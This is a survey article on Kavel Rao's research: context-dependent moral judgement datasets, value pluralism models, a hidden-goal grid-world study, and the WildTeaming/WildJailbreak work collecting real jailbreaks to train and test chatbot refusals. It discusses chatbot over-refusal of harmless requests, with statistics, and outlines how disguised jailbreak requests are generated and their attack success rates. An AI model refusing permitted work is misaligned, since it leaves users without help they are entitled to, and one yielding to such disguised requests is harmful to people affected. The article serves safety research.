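# Kavel Rao: Career and Research on Moral Reasoning and Language Model Safety

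## Rao's career, papers and collaborators

Kavel Rao is an early-career computer scientist known for papers on moral judgement and safety in language models. A language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Rao co-wrote six papers that appeared between 2023 and 2025. Yejin Choi, then a professor at the University of Washington in Seattle, co-wrote four of them. Several other co-authors worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in the same city.

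Readers need a few terms to follow this work. Rather than train a new model for each purpose, developers usually fine-tune an existing one, which means training it further on chosen examples to change its behaviour. People can write these examples, but often another model generates them, and training a model on another model's text is called distillation. Fine-tuning is also a common way to teach a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests. Users try to get round this training with jailbreaks, which are requests worded to make a model give answers that its developers trained it to refuse. Some operators therefore add a classifier, a model that assigns text a label such as harmful or harmless, to catch harmful text that the chatbot fails to block. A chatbot may also refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. For example, it may refuse to explain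 how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill".

### Education and affiliation

Rao was still an undergraduate when most of this work came out. In about late 2024, Choi listed Rao as a current undergraduate member of the lab, without a degree subject or year of entry. The earliest dated item is a dataset of moral judgements that Rao shared on Hugging Face, a site where researchers publish models and data, and last updated on 19 October 2023. The accompanying paper appeared that December, followed by three more in 2024 and two in 2025.

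No source identifies Rao as an Ai2 researcher, though many of Rao's co-authors are at Ai2. The 2024 WildTeaming paper gives Rao's affiliation as the University of Washington alone, while several co-authors list Ai2. In the lab list, Choi writes "AI2" beside the postdoctoral researchers based there and "SNU" beside a student from Seoul National University, but nothing beside Rao's name. The Hugging Face profile page *Kavel Rao* also lists no employer or organisation, but this is weak evidence because people often leave such profiles incomplete. Rao may still have had an Ai2 internship that these sources don't mention.

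Searches found no record of Rao after early 2025, and no personal website, thesis, graduation date or current post. The only views on AI safety they found under Rao's name are shared with co-authors.

### The six papers and Rao's main collaborators

The first two papers are about moral judgement. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* deals with the circumstances that make an action more or less acceptable, and *Value Kaleidoscope* with the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation. Three others are about safety. *WildTeaming at Scale* covers jailbreaks and data for training models to withstand them, *WildGuard* presents a classifier, and *To Err is AI* is a case study in reporting flaws in language models. The remaining paper, *ColorGrid* (2025), is about agents in a grid world.

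| Paper | Year | Venue | Rao's place | Equal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* | 2023 | Findings of EMNLP | 1st of 8 | With Liwei Jiang |
| *Value Kaleidoscope* | 2024 | AAAI (oral) | 9th of 13 | None marked |
| *WildTeaming at Scale* | 2024 | NeurIPS | 2nd of 11 | With Seungju Han |
| *WildGuard* | 2024 | NeurIPS, Datasets and Benchmarks | 2nd of 8 | With Seungju Han |
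| *ColorGrid* | 2025 | Preprint | One of 4 | Two sets of equal contributors |
| *To Err is AI* | 2025 | IAAI | 6th of 13 | None marked |

EMNLP is a conference on language processing, and its Findings are a companion volume to the main proceedings. The ACL Anthology, an archive of papers in that field, lists this one paper under *Kavel Rao*. AAAI and NeurIPS are large general conferences on AI and machine learning, and IAAI is a conference on applied AI. Only some papers accepted at AAAI get a talk. *Value Kaleidoscope* is on AAAI's schedule of talks, *Update Oral accepts paper schedule 2.22.24* (2024), and Jiang puts it in the top 3%.

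In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work. The equal-contribution marks, which Jiang reproduces in a personal publication list, show that Rao is joint first author of two papers, *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* with Jiang and *WildGuard* with Han. On *WildTeaming at Scale*, Rao and Han share the mark in second and third place, behind Jiang as sole lead. An outsider can learn very little about someone's contribution from ninth or sixth place in a list of thirteen.

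Several co-authors appear on more than one of these papers. Choi was a professor at the University of Washington's Paul G. Allen School of Computer Science & Engineering when the four shared papers appeared. An undated profile, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Yejin Choi*, also lists Choi as a senior research manager at Ai2, in charge of the Mosaic project. The profile uses a professorial title that Choi held from 2020 to 2023, so it dates from roughly those years, but it doesn't show when the Ai2 post ended. Choi's two posts help explain why Washington students and Ai2 staff wrote so much together. Choi is now a professor of computer science at Stanford and a senior fellow at its Institute for Human-Centered AI, according to Stanford University's *Yejin Choi*.

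Liwei Jiang, a doctoral student of Choi's, co-wrote five of Rao's papers, all but the grid-world study. Jiang was both a student at the university and, from June 2020 to December 2024, a graduate student researcher at Ai2. Jiang joined the chip maker NVIDIA as a research scientist in April 2026 and defended a doctoral thesis in May.

Nouha Dziri co-wrote the same five papers. She was a postdoctoral researcher in Choi's lab before becoming a research scientist at Ai2. Seungju Han, the student from Seoul National University, was an undergraduate in the lab with Rao and co-wrote *WildTeaming at Scale* and *WildGuard*. Valentina Pyatkin worked on the two papers about moral judgement. She held a Young Investigator post at Ai2, which Choi counts among the lab's postdoctoral positions. These positions are as of late 2024 and may have changed.

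### ColorGrid: an assistant that must infer a changing goal

Rao and three other University of Washington authors released *ColorGrid* in January 2025, with guidance from Natasha Jaques. The study uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and learns to favour the actions that are rewarded. The four authors wanted a test for assistants whose human partner changes goals without saying so. Their example is a surgeon who runs into a complication halfway through an operation and whose robotic assistant has to adapt at once. They compared ColorGrid with six earlier test environments for groups of agents. One of the six has hidden goals and another changes over time, but none combines the two.

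The world is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, a tenth of which contain blocks in one of three colours. A leader and a follower move up, down, left or right, and take a block by stepping onto it. They share the reward, which gains 1 for a block of the current goal colour and loses 1 for a block of either other colour. A new block of the same colour as the one taken then appears in a random empty cell, so the supply stays constant. The goal colour changes with probability 2/3 × 1/32, or about 2.08%, at each step. On average, that is one change every 48 steps, or two to three in the 128 steps that count towards a score.

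The leader stands in for the human and is always given the goal colour. In the hard version of the task, the follower's input includes the blocks and the leader's position but has zeros in place of the goal. The two cannot exchange messages, so the follower can infer the goal only from the leader's actions.

The agents learn through Independent Proximal Policy Optimization (IPPO). Proximal Policy Optimization adjusts an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its next move. It makes moves that turned out better than expected more likely, and limits how far any single update can change the policy. In the independent version, each agent trains its own network. Followers that have to infer the goal also get a memory component, since the leader's past moves are their only evidence.

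An untrained agent runs into blocks more or less at random, so its training depends heavily on the average reward per block. If the goal colour earns g points and each wrong block loses 1, that average is (g − 2)/3. *ColorGrid* tested g = 4, 2 and 1, which give averages of +0.67, 0 and −0.33, and trained a new follower each time beside an expert leader with a frozen policy. At +0.67 the follower took every block it could, whatever the colour. At −0.33 it took none, which *ColorGrid* describes as "harmless but not helpful". Over-refusal in a chatbot is similar, because refusing looks safe when mistakes are penalised more than useful answers are rewarded. The follower often picked the right colour only at 0, and even then it kept taking wrong ones.

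To check that the task was possible, the authors also wrote a follower that learns nothing and takes the shortest route to a block of whatever colour the leader took last. This copying rule scored well above every follower trained with IPPO, including the one in the zero-cost setting. The trained leader did about as well as a hand-written leader that takes the shortest route to a goal block, so IPPO can evidently learn to gather blocks of a known colour. But it did not learn to infer the colour from the leader's behaviour, though the copying rule shows that the behaviour contains that information. The authors therefore call the environment unsolved by IPPO.

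Training could fail even with the goal in plain view. The authors told both agents the colour, trained them for 80 million steps with the full penalty in force from the start, and got a joint score of −1.0 per 128 steps. The agents had learned to keep away from blocks. Phasing the penalty in between steps 4 million and 10 million, so that early mistakes cost little or nothing, raised the score to 32.8. A second aid was to make each network predict the goal colour as a side task, which changes the quantity that training minimises to

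L = L_PPO − κ Σ cᵢ log ĉᵢ

where cᵢ is 1 for the true goal colour and 0 for the other two, ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of colour i, and κ sets the weight of the side task. With κ = 0.2 and no phasing-in, the score was still −0.7. With both aids together it reached 48.8. These figures are averages over three training runs, and the gap between −1.0 and 48.8 is far too large to put down to fine-tuning of the settings.

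The problem returned when the goal was hidden from the follower. The researchers penalised the agents for crowding each other, to leave the follower some blocks of its own, and the follower explored while mistakes went unpenalised. Once the penalty for mistakes began to rise, it went back to collecting nothing. Extra rewards for approaching blocks of the goal colour did not fix this either. The most promising result came from a follower that had first trained with the goal visible, which scored better than one trained from scratch.

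The claim that ColorGrid is "unsolved" is narrower than it may sound. The team tested one algorithm, with a computer-controlled leader and no human players, and compared the hidden-goal followers on a single random seed. They describe the work as exploratory and say they chose to test many configurations rather than run each one many times. When they varied the chance of a goal change from 0 to 75% per step, reward differed little, although a goal that never changes should be much the easiest case. They interpret this as a sign that sparse rewards make ColorGrid hard even without the shifting goal. If so, a low score could mean either that the follower is bad at inferring goals or that it stopped collecting blocks before inference could help. As a next step, the team proposes first training the follower to imitate the copying rule, which would help separate these two explanations.

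## Research on moral judgement and human values

Rao's two papers on morality follow on from Delphi, a model that Jiang, Choi and others trained to judge everyday actions described in a few words. Its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, holds 1.7 million examples of people's judgements from five existing datasets. Delphi soon drew criticism. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) questioned the Norm Bank as a basis for moral judgements and argued that researchers should not assume a future in which technology has to rely on automated moral judgements without human involvement.

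A narrower complaint was that Delphi judged actions without any context, and Choi's group agreed. In *ClarifyDelphi*, Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that offering coffee to a colleague is courteous, but offering it to a toddler is irresponsible. They trained a model to ask a question that would bring out such facts, whereas the model in Rao's first paper supplies the facts itself.

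### Defeasible moral reasoning

A moral judgement is defeasible if added context can strengthen, weaken or overturn it. Most people would call setting a fire dangerous, but they wouldn't mind one at a barbecue and would think worse of one set for revenge. *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?* (Rao, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a task for language models. The model receives an action and a direction, either "more ethical" or "more unethical". It then has to write a context that shifts the judgement of the action in that direction and explain why.

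One entry in their dataset starts from the action "not wanting to be friends with my ex", with the default judgement "it's ok". The action becomes more acceptable if the breakup was really bad and the ex is now dating someone new. The entry's reason is that a friendship would be awkward and uncomfortable. The action becomes less acceptable if the former couple have children together, because raising them jointly would be harder without a friendship, and confusing for the children.

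Earlier datasets tended to limit context to fixed categories, such as the place or people's roles, and gave no reasons. Free text can describe how several facts interact. For example, lighting a fire is normal when camping, but not in a field of dry grass, where the fire is likely to burn out of control.

The task concerns only whether a context makes an action more or less morally acceptable, not whether the action is acceptable overall. Rao and colleagues describe this limit as one way they tried to represent diverse perspectives, but they concede that even this decision is a moral judgement.

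### Iterative self-distillation

The team needed hundreds of thousands of examples. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, was expensive to query, and only about half of the contexts it generated were valid, meaning they shifted the action in the requested direction. So the researchers used GPT-3 only for a first batch, trained a much smaller "student" model on it, and used the student to generate the rest.

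The first batch contained 212,000 contexts, each with a reason, for 60,000 actions. The actions came from Social-Chem-101, a bank of rules of thumb about everyday behaviour and one of the five sources of the Norm Bank. To remove invalid contexts, the team trained a critic, a classifier that predicts whether people would call a context valid. For this, three crowdworkers judged each of about 20,000 contexts from GPT-3, and a majority vote set the label. The critic was right 86% of the time on its test set, but that set included only contexts on which all three crowdworkers had agreed, which were presumably easier. The team then fine-tuned Flan-T5, an open model with 3 billion parameters, on the 85,000 examples left after filtering.

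This student then took over from GPT-3. For each new action, it wrote ten contexts in each direction, and the critic again removed invalid ones. But ten attempts at the same action tend to repeat each other, which a critic that scores one context at a time can't detect. The team therefore added a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates the probability that one sentence implies another. Two contexts count as duplicates if each implies the other. Working down the list, the filter accepts context cᵢ only if, for every context cⱼ it has already accepted,

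P(cᵢ → cⱼ) < 0.5 or P(cⱼ → cᵢ) < 0.5

Two contexts count as duplicates only if each implies the other, so a more specific context can remain. For example, "at a barbecue in a park" implies "at a barbecue", but not the reverse.

The team fine-tuned the student on the 434,000 of its own examples that passed both filters, then repeated the cycle on a second set of actions. The resulting student generated contexts for the remaining 94,000 actions. The researchers pooled these with the earlier training data and raised the critic's pass mark from 0.8 to 0.96. The examples that remained became the dataset δ-Rules-of-Thumb, which they used to train a final student.

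Crowdworkers rated each model on actions that none of the students had seen in training:

| Model | Training examples | Valid contexts (top answer) | Strength of shift | Distinct valid contexts in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | – | 56% | 0.37 | – |
| First student | 85,000 | 54% | 0.42 | 4.78 |
| After one round on its own output | 434,000 | 60% | 0.48 | 5.05 |
| After two rounds | 466,000 | 62% | 0.50 | 5.21 |
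| Final student | 578,000 | 71% | 0.56 | 5.69 |

Strength of shift is the average score across contexts, where a context scores 1 if it changes the action's morality significantly, 0.5 if slightly, and 0 if it is invalid.

The final student clearly beat GPT-3, but it's less clear which steps were responsible. Rao and colleagues argue that successive rounds work better than one, but a student trained on both sets of actions in a single round got the same 62% and 0.50 from human raters as the two-round student, and produced nearly as many distinct contexts (5.08). The largest gain in validity came at the end, when the team raised the pass mark and added more actions, but they did not test the two changes separately. Training on several contexts per action clearly mattered. When the team kept only the student's top answer in each round, the number of distinct contexts fell from 5.21 to 2.16.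 Dropping the NLI filter lowered it only to 4.73.

The paper also reports that the final student outperforms GPT-4. The critic passed 86% of the student's contexts, 77% of GPT-4's and 71% of ChatGPT's. But the same critic had selected the student's training data, which gives the student an unfair advantage. Human raters evaluated only one of the larger models, GPT-3, so the claim that the student beats models many times its size is well supported only for GPT-3.

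### The δ-Rules-of-Thumb dataset

The dataset covers 115,000 actions, with 578,000 contexts and 578,000 reasons, which the paper counts separately to reach its total of 1.2 million entries. Human raters checked a sample of 1,000 and found 85.9% of contexts valid and 98.5% of reasons adequate as explanations of the shift. The paper summarizes their approval as "85.9% to 99.8%", but the top figure is for fluency and grammar. The figure for valid contexts matters most because producing them is the main task, and about one in seven fails. Some of the final student model's errors are trivial additions, such as "staying up all night while in a relationship", and others are far-fetched, such as a chess team made up of people convicted of serious crimes. The model also got the direction of the shift wrong, giving "offering money to someone who is in a vulnerable financial situation" as a context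 that makes offering money worse.

Raters often disagreed about contexts. All three chose the same answer in 57% of cases and at least two did in 82%, while in the remaining 18% no two agreed. The authors argue that such judgements are inherently subjective and that voting makes the final labels reliable. But voting also turns a split opinion into a single label. The critic is trained to predict these labels and then used to filter the dataset, so a minority view of what makes an action worse has little chance of being included.

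The dataset may also inherit GPT-3's biases. Rao and colleagues prompted the final student model for a context that would make the action "not having freedom of speech in" various countries worse. For the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, it produced "in a workplace setting". For Thailand, Korea and Russia, the context was a country with a history of human rights abuses. Rao and colleagues interpret this as Western-centric bias. They cite *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir, 2022) for the finding that such models probably absorb the cultural biases of the people who label their training data. One prompt can't show how widespread the problem is, but the critic is unlikely to fix it, since it was trained on ratings from people who may share the bias.

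Collecting judgements directly from people would avoid relying on GPT-3, but it is hard to do on this scale. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) did so for 300 scenarios. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that they could not check every entry by hand. They say nobody should use the dataset or models for moral advice, and they planned to require a signed user agreement for access. They also left out extreme acts such as genocide, which no context could justify.

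### Value Kaleidoscope

In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) object to using majority votes in AI training because this removes differences of opinion. They draw on value pluralism, the view that several values can be correct and still conflict, with no supreme value to settle the matter. They sort the considerations that bear on a situation into values, rights and duties. Values are goods or ideals that people pursue, such as happiness or freedom. Rights are claims that people have against others or society, and duties are obligations that they owe. Lying to protect a friend's feelings, for example, sets honesty against the friend's well-being.

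The dataset, ValuePrism, covers 31,000 situations that people had typed into Delphi's public demo. For each one, GPT-4 listed and explained the relevant values, rights and duties, and labelled each as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly either. This produced 218,000 entries and cost about $1,044. The researchers then trained Kaleido, a model based on Flan-T5, to do the same tasks and to judge how relevant a given consideration is. Kaleido comes in five sizes, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters. For a new situation, the system generates 100 candidate considerations and removes irrelevant and repetitive ones. The output changes with context, as in Rao's first paper. For example, consent could support or oppose the action in "Leticia kisses Marco", but it opposes the action when the text adds that Marco doesn't agree.

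In the main human evaluation, crowdworkers compared Kaleido's lists with GPT-4's for 200 situations. A score of 50% would be a tie. The 3-billion-parameter version won 55.5% of comparisons overall, 65.1% on coverage and 58.9% on accuracy. The largest version won 58.3%, 71.1% and 62.5%. Part of the advantage may come from length, since Kaleido listed about eight items per situation and GPT-4 seven. When limited to five items, Kaleido lost on all three measures.

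Kaleido also depends on GPT-4 for its judgments of relevance. The researchers trained it with GPT-4's items for a situation as positive examples and items from other situations as negative ones. They acknowledge that this is closer to teaching Kaleido what GPT-4 would mention than what people find relevant. Kaleido's relevance scores correlated only weakly with the share of people who called an item relevant, at 0.25 to 0.31 depending on model size.

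The paper went further than Rao's first in asking whose values its data represents. In a basic quality check, all three raters approved 91% of GPT-4's entries, and raters suggested a missing consideration only 0.35% of the time. The researchers then surveyed 613 people in the United States, recruited with marginalised groups in mind. Respondents agreed with the entries 81% of the time and reported a missing perspective 30% of the time. The researchers explain that someone can find an entry reasonable without agreeing with it, and that many respondents did not say what was missing. Even so, the survey suggests much less complete coverage than the quality check did.

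They found no significant differences between demographic groups after correcting for the number of tests. This is weak evidence that the groups agree, because few members of each group rated any one item. For example, 11 of 14 liberals but none of the three conservatives agreed that redistributing rich people's land might make its use more efficient. Demographic groups may also be a poor way to look for moral disagreement. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred people's values from their past judgements and grouped people by those values. These groups predicted judgements far better than the same number of demographic groups.

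Kaleido's lists can also produce a verdict on an action a:

V(a) = Σ R(v|a) × V(v|a)

The sum runs over the listed values, rights and duties. R(v|a) is the relevance of item v to action a, and V(v|a) measures how far v supports or opposes a. A user can see what each item contributes and give unwanted ones a weight of zero. On judgements from Social-Chem-101, these verdicts matched the human label 48% of the time, barely better than always giving the most common answer (47%). Delphi, which had been trained on this kind of data, reached 78%.

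A later test of steering by chosen values was also discouraging. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) asked models to choose the reply to a moral question that best fitted a target profile, such as high on care and low on authority. The team worked at the software company Kitware, and their funding came from the same contract with DARPA, the US military's research agency, as that of both of Rao's papers on morality. Kaleido did "only marginally better than random selection", though it was about as accurate for profiles low on every value as for profiles high on every value. The paper's own method averaged only 55% to 56% on the moral questions, so the task is evidently hard. The task also differs from Kaleido's training, which used people's descriptions of actions rather than chatbot replies.

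### Plausible moral text and moral understanding

In both of Rao's papers, raters judged what a model wrote. Their approval can't show that the model understands the reasons it gives, or that those reasons would guide its choices. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance (producing acceptable output) and moral competence (producing it for the right reasons). Haas and colleagues warn of a "facsimile problem", in which a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Rao's student model could have this problem, since the team trained it on text selected for looking valid to human raters.

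*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested 13 language models and scored the explanations of their moral choices on a six-stage scale of moral development. The explanations clustered in the top two stages, far more than people's do. But some models gave these high-stage explanations for choices typical of a low stage.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) is more optimistic. In the study, leading models wrote marking schemes for moral analyses of particular cases, and these captured 83% to 89% of the considerations in schemes written by people. Kaleido was built in large part to identify such considerations. The paper argues only that recent papers have overstated the evidence of poor moral reasoning, and leaves open whether the models' performance amounts to genuine competence.

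Newer tests also cover the ability that Rao's first paper set out to teach. *MoReBench* (2025) marks models partly on whether they identify "defeaters", facts that would change how the reasoning should go. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) instead tests a model's own choices. It adds context to moral dilemmas while keeping the available actions and main outcomes fixed, and measures how often a model switches to the other action. Rao and colleagues tested whether a model could write a context that changes a judgement, but not whether such a context would change the model's own judgement.

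## WildJailbreak: open data for safety training

Context can also mislead a model, which is how many jailbreaks work. But some harmless requests look like jailbreaks, and Rao later worked on training chatbots to tell the two apart. In *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), Jiang, Rao and colleagues collected jailbreaks from logs of real chatbot conversations and used them to generate training examples. The resulting dataset, WildJailbreak, contains 262,000 requests, each with the answer a safe model should give.

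### The shortage of open safety data

Many developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run the model. But in mid-2024, according to the paper, the developers of leading models all kept their safety training data private, even when they released the weights. Other researchers could test how safe a model with public weights was, but couldn't see which examples had made it safe. The few public safety datasets contained mostly direct requests and hardly any realistic jailbreaks.

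The authors tested 25 chat models on their own jailbreaks and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. The rate was 60% to 69% for Vicuna and Tulu 2, two families trained on open data, but 30% to 39% for versions of GPT-4 and 15% and 25% for the two Llama 3 models. The authors took this as a sign that open training data needed improvement. The comparison is loose, though, because these models differ in much more than their safety data. GPT-3.5 was also trained on closed data, yet its rate was 44% to 61%.

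### Four kinds of request

Requests in WildJailbreak are either vanilla or adversarial, and either harmful or benign. Vanilla requests are direct, while adversarial ones are written in the disguised style of a jailbreak.

| Type | Requests | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla harmful | 50,050 | Refusal written by GPT-3.5 |
| Vanilla benign | 50,050 | Helpful answer written by GPT-3.5 |
| Adversarial harmful | 82,728 | Refusal copied from the vanilla version |
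| Adversarial benign | 78,706 | Helpful answer written by GPT-3.5 |

GPT-4 generated the vanilla requests. The harmful ones cover 13 categories of risk, including fraud, hate speech, false information and breaches of privacy. The benign ones either use alarming words innocently, as in "How do I exterminate pests in my house?", or raise a sensitive subject without harmful intent. GPT-4 and an open model, Mixtral, then produced the adversarial versions of both.

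The researchers told GPT-3.5 to refuse as helpfully as it could, for instance by warning the user and suggesting a lawful alternative. They used the same refusal for each disguised request and the plain request behind it. In effect, the training teaches a model to respond to what the user is really asking for.

A classifier helped sort harmful requests from benign ones. On 3,091 requests that people had labelled, it correctly classified 90% of the vanilla requests but only 81% of the adversarial ones. Some adversarial requests in the dataset therefore probably have the wrong label, and a few labelled benign may teach a model to comply when it should refuse.

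### What training on the data did

The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open Meta model with 7 billion parameters, on 500,000 examples. Of these, 300,000 covered general skills and came from the training data for Tulu 2, an Ai2 model family. The team had first removed refusals from that data because some of those answers began by refusing and then complied anyway. The other 200,000 examples came from WildJailbreak, in equal numbers from its four parts.

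They compared the result with three baselines: the same model trained on the original Tulu 2 data, on the version without refusals, and on that version plus older public safety datasets. HarmBench is a standard set of direct harmful requests, and the second column covers user-written jailbreaks.

| Training data | HarmBench: attack success | User-written jailbreaks: attack success | WildJailbreak test: attack success | WildJailbreak test: benign requests refused |
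|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Tulu 2 | 20.8% | 49.7% | 60.4% | 1.6% |
| Tulu 2 without refusals | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| The same, plus older safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| The same, plus WildJailbreak | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The fall from 20.8% to 3.1% is for HarmBench's main category. Across all its categories, the rate fell from 24.7% to 9.1%. It barely changed for requests to reproduce copyrighted text (21.3% to 20.0%), even though WildJailbreak covers copyright.

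The model did worse on HarmBench when trained on the older safety data than with no safety data. The authors suspect this is because much of the older data consists of pairs of answers with one marked as better, and the better answer can still be bad. The older data is therefore a weak baseline. One of the older datasets, HH-RLHF, worked better when used alone, with an attack success rate of 45.3%, still far above WildJailbreak's 3.1%.

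General ability changed little. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older model, the WildJailbreak model scored 74.6%, compared with 75.9% for the model trained on Tulu 2 without refusals. On MT-Bench, a test of longer conversations, the WildJailbreak model scored 6.29 out of 10, compared with 5.84. The authors report this as a notable gain, but it may be noise, since models trained on 120,000 and 160,000 WildJailbreak examples scored only 5.86 and 5.97.

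Knowledge scores held steady, coding scores rose slightly, and school mathematics scores fell from 35.0% to 33.0%. Scores on a test of harder reasoning fell from 45.0% to 42.4%, and every model trained on at least 40,000 WildJailbreak examples showed a similar drop. But a model trained on the original Tulu 2 data, with its refusals left in, also scored 42.4%. If training on refusals does reduce reasoning ability, WildJailbreak's refusals seem to reduce it no more than the ones they replaced.

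### Why the benign half matters

Training on harmful requests alone looked even better at first. It cut attack success on the WildJailbreak test to 0.2%, but the model then refused 54.4% of the benign look-alikes. The authors' accuracy score gives equal weight to resisting attacks and answering harmless requests:

accuracy = [(100 − attack success) + (100 − benign refusals)] / 2

For the model trained only on harmful requests, this average is (99.8 + 45.6) / 2 = 72.7%. For the model trained on all four parts, it is (98.3 + 98.4) / 2, about 98.4%. The original Tulu 2 model scored 69.0% for the opposite reason, since it answered nearly every benign request but most attacks worked. A model that refused everything or complied with everything would score 50%.

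The problem appeared mostly on disguised requests, so a developer who tested only plain questions could easily have missed it. On XSTest, an outside benchmark of plain questions that merely sound dangerous, the model trained only on harmful requests refused 10.0% of the safe ones, compared with 8.8% for the model trained on all four parts and 9.6% for the model trained on the original Tulu 2 data.

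Vanilla and adversarial examples also had different effects. Training on vanilla data alone lowered the attack success rate on HarmBench to 1.9%, but 57.5% of disguised attacks still worked. Training on adversarial data alone lowered the success rate of disguised attacks to 2.5% but left the HarmBench rate at 20.8%. Learning to refuse disguised harmful requests evidently did not teach the model to refuse all direct ones.

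### How much data it takes

The team varied the amount of safety data, mixing 150,000 general examples with between 2,000 and 60,000 from WildJailbreak. The first 2,000 produced most of the reduction in attack success, which fell from 72.5% to 9.5% on the WildJailbreak test and from 69.2% to 6.9% on HarmBench. With 60,000, the rates were 2.3% and 2.5%.

Training on the small set of examples also raised refusals of benign look-alikes from 0.4% to 8.8%. With 60,000 examples, that rate fell to 3.2%, and fewer attacks succeeded. Training on 60,000 vanilla examples and no adversarial ones helped much less, with 57.0% of disguised attacks still succeeding.

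### Limits of the tests

The 98.4% figure comes from a test set that the authors made with the same method as the training data. Its 2,000 harmful requests start from HarmBench rather than the training requests, but their disguises come from the same collection. The authors also kept only attacks that had worked on at least one of several weak models, which makes untrained models look worse. The user-written jailbreaks are a more independent check, and about one in seven still worked after training. On another outside set of jailbreaks, the refusal rate rose from 74.8% to 86.8%, a useful but much smaller gain.

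The paper also gives two sizes for the benign test set, 250 requests in the main text and 210 in the appendix. The published percentages fit 250, since a refusal rate of 0.4% is exactly one in 250. But *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), which used the dataset to test another defence, counted 210. Repeating the experiment on those 210 requests may give slightly different over-refusal rates.

A model might also learn to recognise GPT-4's phrasing instead of harmful intent. The phrase "how can I" occurs 7,466 times in the vanilla benign requests but is not among the 25 most common three-word phrases in the vanilla harmful ones, the last of which occurs 415 times. The XSTest results are evidence against the worst version of this worry, because other people wrote those questions and the model did not become more likely to refuse the safe ones. The authors concede that their synthetic requests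 don't fully resemble what users write and may carry the style of the models that generated them.

All the trained models came from one family and were small by 2024 standards, with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The larger models did about as well as the smaller ones. The tests also used fixed lists of requests, whereas a real attacker can keep changing a request until it works.

### Later use of the data

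The best-documented later uses are in Ai2's own open models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of such models, lists 41,100 WildJailbreak requests in the fine-tuning data for the family's 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 49,965 in the data for its chat models. Ai2 reused the safety requests from its earlier project *Tulu 3* (2024), but not the answers. It used DeepSeek R1 to write new answers for the reasoning models, and GPT-4.1 to replace answers by older models such as GPT-3.5 in the chat data.

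A model's safety depends on more than the requests it is trained on. After fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model averaged 65.8 on Olmo 3's safety tests and the chat model of the same size averaged 89.5, although both had trained on many of the same requests. The two models learned from different answers to those requests, and the chat model started from the fine-tuned reasoning model, so it went through safety training twice. *Olmo 3* doesn't measure the effects of these two differences separately.

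These projects also examined how safety data affects general ability. *Tulu 3* reports that removing all its safety data left most other skills roughly unchanged. In a trial for Olmo 3, adding safety data to a basic mix lowered the average over eight general tests from 29.0 to 27.0. At a later training stage, however, removing the safety requests lowered the average over nine tests from 54.3 to 51.0. A single coding test accounts for more than half of each change, so neither is good evidence that safety data harms or helps general ability. WildJailbreak supplies a little under half of Olmo 3's safety requests, and its share of any effect is unknown.

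Researchers still use the dataset to develop new defences. *ReSI* (2026), which presents a method for repeatedly improving a model's safety, takes its safety training requests from WildJailbreak. It labels the accompanying test set "in-distribution" and adds separate tests with harder attacks and with attacks that adapt to the model. This is a sensible way to use WildJailbreak now, because a high score on its test set mainly shows that a model has learned the kind of example it trained on.

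Overlap with other datasets can cause a similar problem. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a detector trained on WildGuardMix, the data released with Rao's WildGuard classifier, and tested on WildJailbreak. The two datasets draw on some of the same chat logs, which may have inflated the detector's results. The researchers therefore also measured its performance on the 412 test requests least like the training data. Performance dropped only modestly, but they still recommend that future studies exclude test requests similar to the training data.

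### The argument over open release

Ai2 published the work on 28 June 2024 as part of its Safety Toolkit. The release included WildJailbreak, the code that generated it, the two fine-tuned models, and WildGuard and its training data. In the announcement, *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*, Dziri (2024) warned that economic and military pressures would probably make AI advance faster than efforts to make it safe. The toolkit was meant to let researchers and companies work on safety together.

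Jiang and colleagues similarly argue in the paper that the shortage of public data and lessons makes it hard for researchers to build robustly safe models, and that the field needs shared standards for finding and fixing failures before they cause public harm. Their experiments support part of this argument, since outsiders could not have discovered the role of benign look-alikes by studying a finished model whose training data was secret.

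A large collection of jailbreaks, with code for making more, could also help attackers. The authors accept that their materials can draw harmful answers from models, but argue that the risk added to what already exists is far smaller than the benefit to safety research. This argument is fairly persuasive for the dataset. Its disguises derive from jailbreaks that ordinary users had already tried, and its harmful requests come with refusals rather than dangerous information. Developers can also train models against a fixed set of examples, which makes those examples less useful to attackers over time.

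The argument is weaker for the code, which can produce new attacks on new models. The paper reports that its method finds up to 4.6 times as many different successful attacks as earlier methods, so by its own account the added risk can't be negligible. The paper doesn't estimate either the risk or the benefit.

They planned to limit the dataset to researchers who gave a valid reason for needing it. The check on the fine-tuned models is lighter. Ai2's *Model Card for llama2-7b-WildJailbreak* says access is automatic for anyone who fills in a form and accepts the institute's guidelines for responsible use. That may be reasonable for a model trained to refuse, but the same check would do little to stop a determined attacker from getting the dataset.

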